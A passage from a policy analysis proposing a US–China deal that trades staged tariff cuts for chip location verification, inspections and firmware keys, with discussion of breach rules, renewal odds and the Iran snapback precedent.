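Each chip would provide attestation and location verification, with no function for remote shutdown. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says that timed signals can place a chip within about 50 miles and that a software update can add them. That precision requires a server nearby, so China would have to accept sealed servers close to its data centres. A reply within one millisecond proves that a chip is no more than 150 kilometres away, but a server in Seoul could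 not get such a reply from Inner Mongolia. Engineers from both countries could address China's worry about backdoors by building the servers to pass only a random number in one direction and a signed answer in the other.

The replies would show how many registered chips were in each place and which firmware they ran, but not what the chips were computing. Inspectors could not easily find this out by visiting. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no distinguishing physical traces in a data centre. A limit on training would therefore need further checks, such as rerunning part of the work a company says it has done.

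### Who would check the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but only four rely on verification functions inside the chip. Inspectors matter especially for Ascend chips because Huawei would issue the certificates used to authenticate their keys. An American inspector could choose chips at random, query them directly by cable and compare their firmware with an approved copy.

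Random sampling would keep the visits manageable. If 5 percent of the chips in a cluster ran altered firmware, a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. But sampling works only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to a particular owner. Of the remainder, they could attribute 1.1 million to China but not to particular companies. China's first declaration would have to account for those chips, and American intelligence agencies would have to judge whether the declaration was complete.

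China would get the same rights over large American clusters. It has little reason to value a register of its own chips, but it might value knowing how much computing power American companies have and where. The United States would find this hard to promise, because export law lets the Commerce Department put conditions on chips that leave the country but not on chips that American companies install at home. The president would probably need a new law, or voluntary agreements with a few large companies, before Chinese inspectors could query those chips.

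The two governments could give this work to the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and leave tariff lists to the Board of Trade. The ZTE settlement also put American-chosen monitors inside a Chinese company, but ZTE was close to collapse and had no right to inspect anyone in return.

### Tariff cuts in stages

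Tariff relief is probably a better offer to China than chips. According to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because China had become less eager for relief from them. The United States would do better to cut tariffs that have been in place since Trump's first term than to withdraw the duty it proposed in November, because China could consider a withdrawn proposal worthless.

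In the example, the United States would cut a 25 percent tariff to 10 percent on Chinese goods worth $30 billion a year. The Shenzhen talks covered cuts on roughly $60 billion of goods in total, according to BigGo Finance, so officials already work with lists of this size. Each five-point cut would save importers and their suppliers about $1.5 billion a year if trade stayed the same, though China might well ask for more.

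| Stage | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | Declares exported accelerators and large clusters; tests the replies at two data centres | Declares its own large clusters and runs the same test at two of them |
| End of the first year | Updates the firmware of exported chips | Cuts the tariff to 20 percent; exempts chips that reply from its Ascend guidance |
| End of the second year | Gets replies from 95 percent of the chips in declared clusters | Cuts the tariff to 15 percent; gets replies from American clusters |
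| From about 2030 | Puts a tamper-resistant key into new chips | Cuts the tariff to 10 percent; requires the same key in new American chips |

Small steps limit what either government can lose if the other stops. The London talks of June 2025 are a precedent. Lutnick said then that the United States would ease its export measures as China approved rare-earth licences (Fortune, 2025).

The table omits rare earths because the United States would hesitate to punish a breach if doing so put its magnet supplies at risk. The two governments could announce new mineral licences on the same day but put them in a separate document. They already handle the two subjects somewhat separately. The Next Web observed that rare earths and chips were "in the same negotiating folder" in Beijing in May but did not progress together.

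### What would count as a breach

Some chips will fail to reply for innocent reasons. If 2 percent of the chips in a cluster of 100,000 are under repair on an average day, 2,000 will not reply. The 95 percent target allows for this, but a cheat could remove another 3,000 chips from each of ten such clusters, still meet the target, and assemble a hidden cluster of 30,000. Inspectors would therefore need the serial numbers of the chips that don't reply and the right to see a sample of them, even when the target is met.

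The agreement could treat a low reply rate as grounds for questions. It could reserve "breach" for conduct that is hard to explain innocently, such as altered firmware on many chips, an undeclared cluster above the size limit, or refusal to admit inspectors for 30 days. A breach would raise the tariff by one five-point step, and the tariff would fall again once inspectors confirmed that China had corrected the breach.

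The deal would have to define American breaches just as precisely. New duties on the listed goods would obviously count, as would refusing Chinese inspectors. New export controls are harder to classify. China called the Ascend guidance a breach of the Geneva truce, and Chinese experts quoted by Ma in November 2026 were still urging the United States to stop using new restrictions as leverage. If the United States wants to remain free to add controls, the text has to say so, and China will probably want a concession in return. Both governments would also need to sign the same text, which they did not do at Busan.

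### Chips last longer than truces

Designing an AI chip and bringing it into production usually takes two to three years, and data centres may use it for about five more. US–China truces have had terms of two months to a year. China announced its latest extension a day before the truce was due to expire, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firmware updates, better chip security and operating licences could together restrict chips to inference after they have left the factory. However, a feature that exists only in firmware is easier to remove or fake than one that relies on a protected key in the silicon. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that hardware-enabled mechanisms may take several years to develop and deploy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing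 Plan A* gives one to two years for equipment to monitor data centres, which is at least as long as the longest truce term so far.

Huawei's schedule adds to the delay. In 2025 the company announced four generations of Ascend processors through 2028, according to RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025). Its engineers have probably already settled much of the design of those chips, so the example puts the new key in 2030. Older chips would remain in use for years after that. If China installed the same number of chips every year and each lasted five years, a fifth of its working chips would have the new key after one year, and three fifths after three.

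A deal that had to be renewed every year might not last long enough to matter. If each renewal had an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of five in a row would be about 33 percent. For the deal to have an 80 percent chance of surviving all five, each renewal would need a nearly 96 percent chance of success. With 90-day terms, there would be about twenty renewals in five years, and each would need a chance of almost 99 percent.

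Nobody knows how likely the two governments are to renew their truce again. They have renewed it three times out of three, in August 2025, at Busan and in November 2026. A common rule for very short records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives four out of five, or 80 percent. If renewals were independent, the chance of five in a row would be about 33 percent, but they are not. If relations are equally likely to be good throughout, with a 95 percent chance at each renewal, or bad throughout, with a 65 percent chance, the average for the first renewal is still 80 percent, and the chance of five in a row rises to about 44 percent.

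Negotiators could give the chip agreement no end date and let either side leave after 12 months' notice. The agreement would then stay in force until one side left, whereas a truce ends unless both governments renew it. The notice period would give each side a year to prepare, and the chips should keep replying during that year.

### Which side is exposed first

The United States could restore a suspended tariff in a day if its original notice allowed for that, which makes an early tariff cut a fairly safe concession. If China accepted the cut and never updated its firmware, the United States would lose some revenue and bargaining power but could soon restore the tariff. It would be in a much worse position if it had let China buy advanced chips or chipmaking machines instead, because it could not recall them.

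China faces a different danger, since it could reverse its firmware within weeks but could not take back what the United States had learned from the first declarations and replies. It would be exposed as soon as it declared its clusters, even before the United States reimposed any tariff, because American military planners would then have a list of important data centres. Simultaneous declarations would reduce this risk by giving China a comparable list, though American companies already disclose more about their data centres.

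The United States becomes more exposed later, if it comes to rely on the register. If it decided against a new control because the replies showed that Chinese clusters were small, China could then switch off the replies and keep every chip it had built in the meantime. The United States would notice at once but might need years to make up for not having imposed the control. Treating the register as a substitute for intelligence gathering would be unwise, especially before the new keys are widespread.

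### Three structures compared

The two governments could combine chips with tariffs, minerals and farm trade in several ways, which differ in what one dispute can bring down.

| Structure | Leverage over the chip promise | Hostage risk |
|---|---|---|
| One package that stands or falls together | Greatest on paper, since a breach ends every benefit | None removed |
| Separate agreements signed on the same day | Strong until signature, then weak | Formal link removed; retaliation still possible |
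| Chip agreement with its own penalties and a protective clause | Limited to the tariff cuts in the agreement | Formal link removed; retaliation has a price |

Under a single package, China risks losing everything if it switches off the replies, but a dispute over any other subject could also end the chip promise. Suppose chips, tariffs, minerals and farm trade each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of causing a dispute that ends the agreement it falls under. A chip agreement that only a chip dispute could end would have about a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, compared with 36 percent for the single package. The difference would be smaller if one crisis, such as a blockade of Taiwan, would end the deals on all four subjects anyway.

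Separate agreements signed on the same day let each government accept something it dislikes in return for something it wants, but nothing connects the agreements afterwards. China could keep its tariff cut and drop the chip features, and the United States would have to break its own tariff agreement to respond. Separate agreements therefore suit promises that each side would keep anyway. A reciprocal register might become such a promise if Chinese officials came to value the American data, but they are unlikely to find it useful in the first year.

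The protected chip agreement would be tied only to the $30 billion list of goods. The United States could raise tariffs on those goods only for a breach of the chip terms. The protective clause would bar either government from suspending its obligations under the agreement because of a dispute over anything else, including soybeans, minerals and Taiwan. Both would remain free to retaliate in other areas.

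Such a clause cannot force a government to cooperate. China could suspend the chip replies in a dispute over Taiwan, as it suspended drug talks in 2022. But under a protected agreement that suspension would be a breach and would bring back the tariffs, whereas suspending the drug talks triggered no such penalty. The clause would bind the United States less securely, because Congress could still pass a law that raised the tariffs or banned the inspections.

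This structure fits the worked example best, but its leverage is modest. A tariff cut worth up to $4.5 billion a year might persuade China to keep sending replies it considers harmless, but probably not to reveal a secret military cluster.

### Snapback and the Iran nuclear deal

Snapback is meant to make a penalty believable by arranging its return in advance. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China. Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on uranium enrichment, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. If a participant told the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

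President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Council replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger it until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power was due to expire. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned a month later.

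The procedure worked as designed, but it did not restore Iran's compliance. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent. It suspended cooperation with inspectors in July, after Israeli and American air strikes. Russia and China refused to recognise the return of the sanctions as valid, which weakened their effect. The six-year delay also shows that an automatic penalty still depends on a government willing to trigger it. European governments hoped to save the agreement, and triggering snapback would have meant giving up on it.

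A five-point tariff increase would be easier to use because it would not end the chip agreement. The United States could also let the lower tariff lapse unless officials certify every three months that enough chips have replied, so that a breach would not go unpunished through inaction. But a president angry about something else could withhold the certificate, so the test should rely on reply counts that both governments can see.

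American law complicates a snapback planned several years ahead. Section 301 tariffs can lapse after four years, so the duty the United States meant to restore might no longer exist. The government would need to keep the legal basis for the full tariff in force while charging the lower rate.

The penalty also has to be easy to lift. Once the UN sanctions on Iran had returned, removing them required a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so Iran had little assurance that renewed compliance would bring relief. A chip agreement could fix a date for the tariff to fall again if Chinese data centres resumed their replies and passed an inspection, which would give China a reason to comply even after a breach.
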